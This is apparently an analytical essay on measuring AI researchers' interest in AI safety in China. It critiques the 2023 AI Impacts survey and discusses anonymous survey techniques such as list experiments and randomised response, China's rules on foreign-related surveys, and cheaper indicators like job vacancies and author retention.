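AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, and about 14% took part. Half of those who answered one question put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. Several researchers told Scientific American that the questions were slanted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam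 took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a fair reason to ask, but if sceptics like Dietterich see the questions and leave, the remaining respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole.

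Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from groups linked to effective altruism. Some researchers in China suspect that American safety warnings are meant to hold their country back, so a foreign safety charity's name on the invitation could put off even more people there. The organisers should recruit a known sceptic to help write the questions and publish the questionnaire before collecting answers. They should also interview Chinese researchers first, instead of translating an American poll. Field built nine statements from 42 interviews with AI experts, and interviews in China might produce quite different objections.

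### Anonymity and indirect questions

Saying you want to test AI agents is probably not sensitive in China now that Xi has called for safeguards against loss of control. The greater danger is that respondents will say they're interested because it sounds patriotic. Questions about slowing AI development, or about whether companies should stop releasing their model weights, are riskier to answer honestly.

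If the survey were fully anonymous, the organisers couldn't check who replied. As a compromise, they could give each large group, such as university authors who have published on safety, its own shared link. They would then know each group's response rate but not who had answered. They should pay respondents through a separate form, because a WeChat payment can identify the recipient.

Indirect methods protect people further. In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Half see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "companies should delay releasing their most capable models." If the two groups' averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. The method needs a very large sample. If the standard deviation of people's counts is about 1, an estimate within 5 points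 takes about 6,100 answers. At a 17% response rate, that means 36,000 invitations, around twice the number of AI authors in China.

In randomised response, a cheaper method, each respondent privately rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, and tells the truth otherwise. Nobody can know whether a particular "yes" is sincere, but researchers can still estimate the overall share. If 40% say yes, the estimate is (40% − 16.7%) × 1.5, or 35%. When opinion is evenly divided, about 865 answers are needed to match the precision of 385 direct answers. Some respondents will find the procedure odd or cheat, so it is best kept for one or two political questions.

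### Rules on foreign surveys

A foreign university can't legally just email a questionnaire to researchers in China. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004) cover surveys that foreigners commission, fund or help to run. They also cover a purely Chinese survey if its data or results will go to a foreign organisation. "Foreign" means outside mainland China's customs territory, so it probably includes a university in Hong Kong.

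A Chinese institution with a special licence must carry out the survey. Social surveys, which include questionnaires and interviews on non-commercial subjects, also need approval for each project. Under the bureau's procedure, the institution submits the contract, survey plan and full questionnaire. There is no fee, and officials have up to 20 working days to decide, which the 2004 rules let them extend by ten. Any change to an approved project needs new approval.

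The front page of the questionnaire must show the licence number and the approving authority, and state that taking part is voluntary. An official approval number may reassure some researchers and make others more careful about what they write.

The rules ban surveys that could endanger national security, leak state secrets or undermine social stability. *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004), published by CECC, a commission of the US Congress, reports that officials said the rules were meant to protect these interests. Questions about salaries and research subjects seem unlikely to be refused on these grounds, but questions about whether the government regulates AI well might be.

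The 2004 rules are still in use, and Chongqing's statistics bureau cited them in June 2025 as a legal basis for its own procedures. The penalties have also grown. The 2004 rules set fines of 500 to 1,000 yuan for non-commercial surveys, but the State Council's *Regulations for the Implementation of the Statistics Law* (2017) allow fines of up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000), even if the survey made no money.

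A Chinese university could avoid the approval process by running the survey with domestic money and sharing no data abroad. The 2004 rules don't say whether publishing results openly counts as giving them to foreigners, so the organisers would need legal advice first. A domestic sponsor would also be less likely to raise suspicion, and the survey could leave out political questions without making the job questions less useful.

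### Cheaper indicators

Existing records could provide yearly evidence for much less money, although each measures something narrower than interest.

| Indicator | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per place on a programme | Qualified applicants to the same programme each year | A change in the stipend changes who applies |
| Safety vacancies | Tasks, salary, and the dates when the employer posts and fills each job | Employers withdraw some adverts without hiring anyone |
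| Thesis topics | The share of a random sample of AI doctoral theses that deal with frontier safety | The supervisor may have chosen the topic, several years earlier |
| Authors who stay for three years | The share of new safety authors who still publish on safety three years later | Graduates who do safety work at companies often stop publishing |

If a company fills its other research posts in six weeks but its safety posts stay open for six months at the same pay, either few people want the safety posts or few have the skills. The employer's interview records would help show which.

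The best evidence of lasting interest is whether authors stay in the field. Concordia's records go back to April 2023, so the earliest authors in them can already be followed for three years. Suppose 100 people published their first frontier safety paper in 2023, and by 2026, 30 were still publishing on safety, 40 were publishing on other subjects and 30 had stopped publishing. The share who stayed would be 30% of the original 100, or 43% of the 70 still publishing.

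Neither figure means much without a comparison group, such as people who published their first paper on image generation in 2023. If 30% of that group also stayed with their subject, researchers are about as likely to stay in safety as in image generation. Someone should also look up the 30 people who stopped publishing, since a few may now be testing models at ByteDance or Alibaba.
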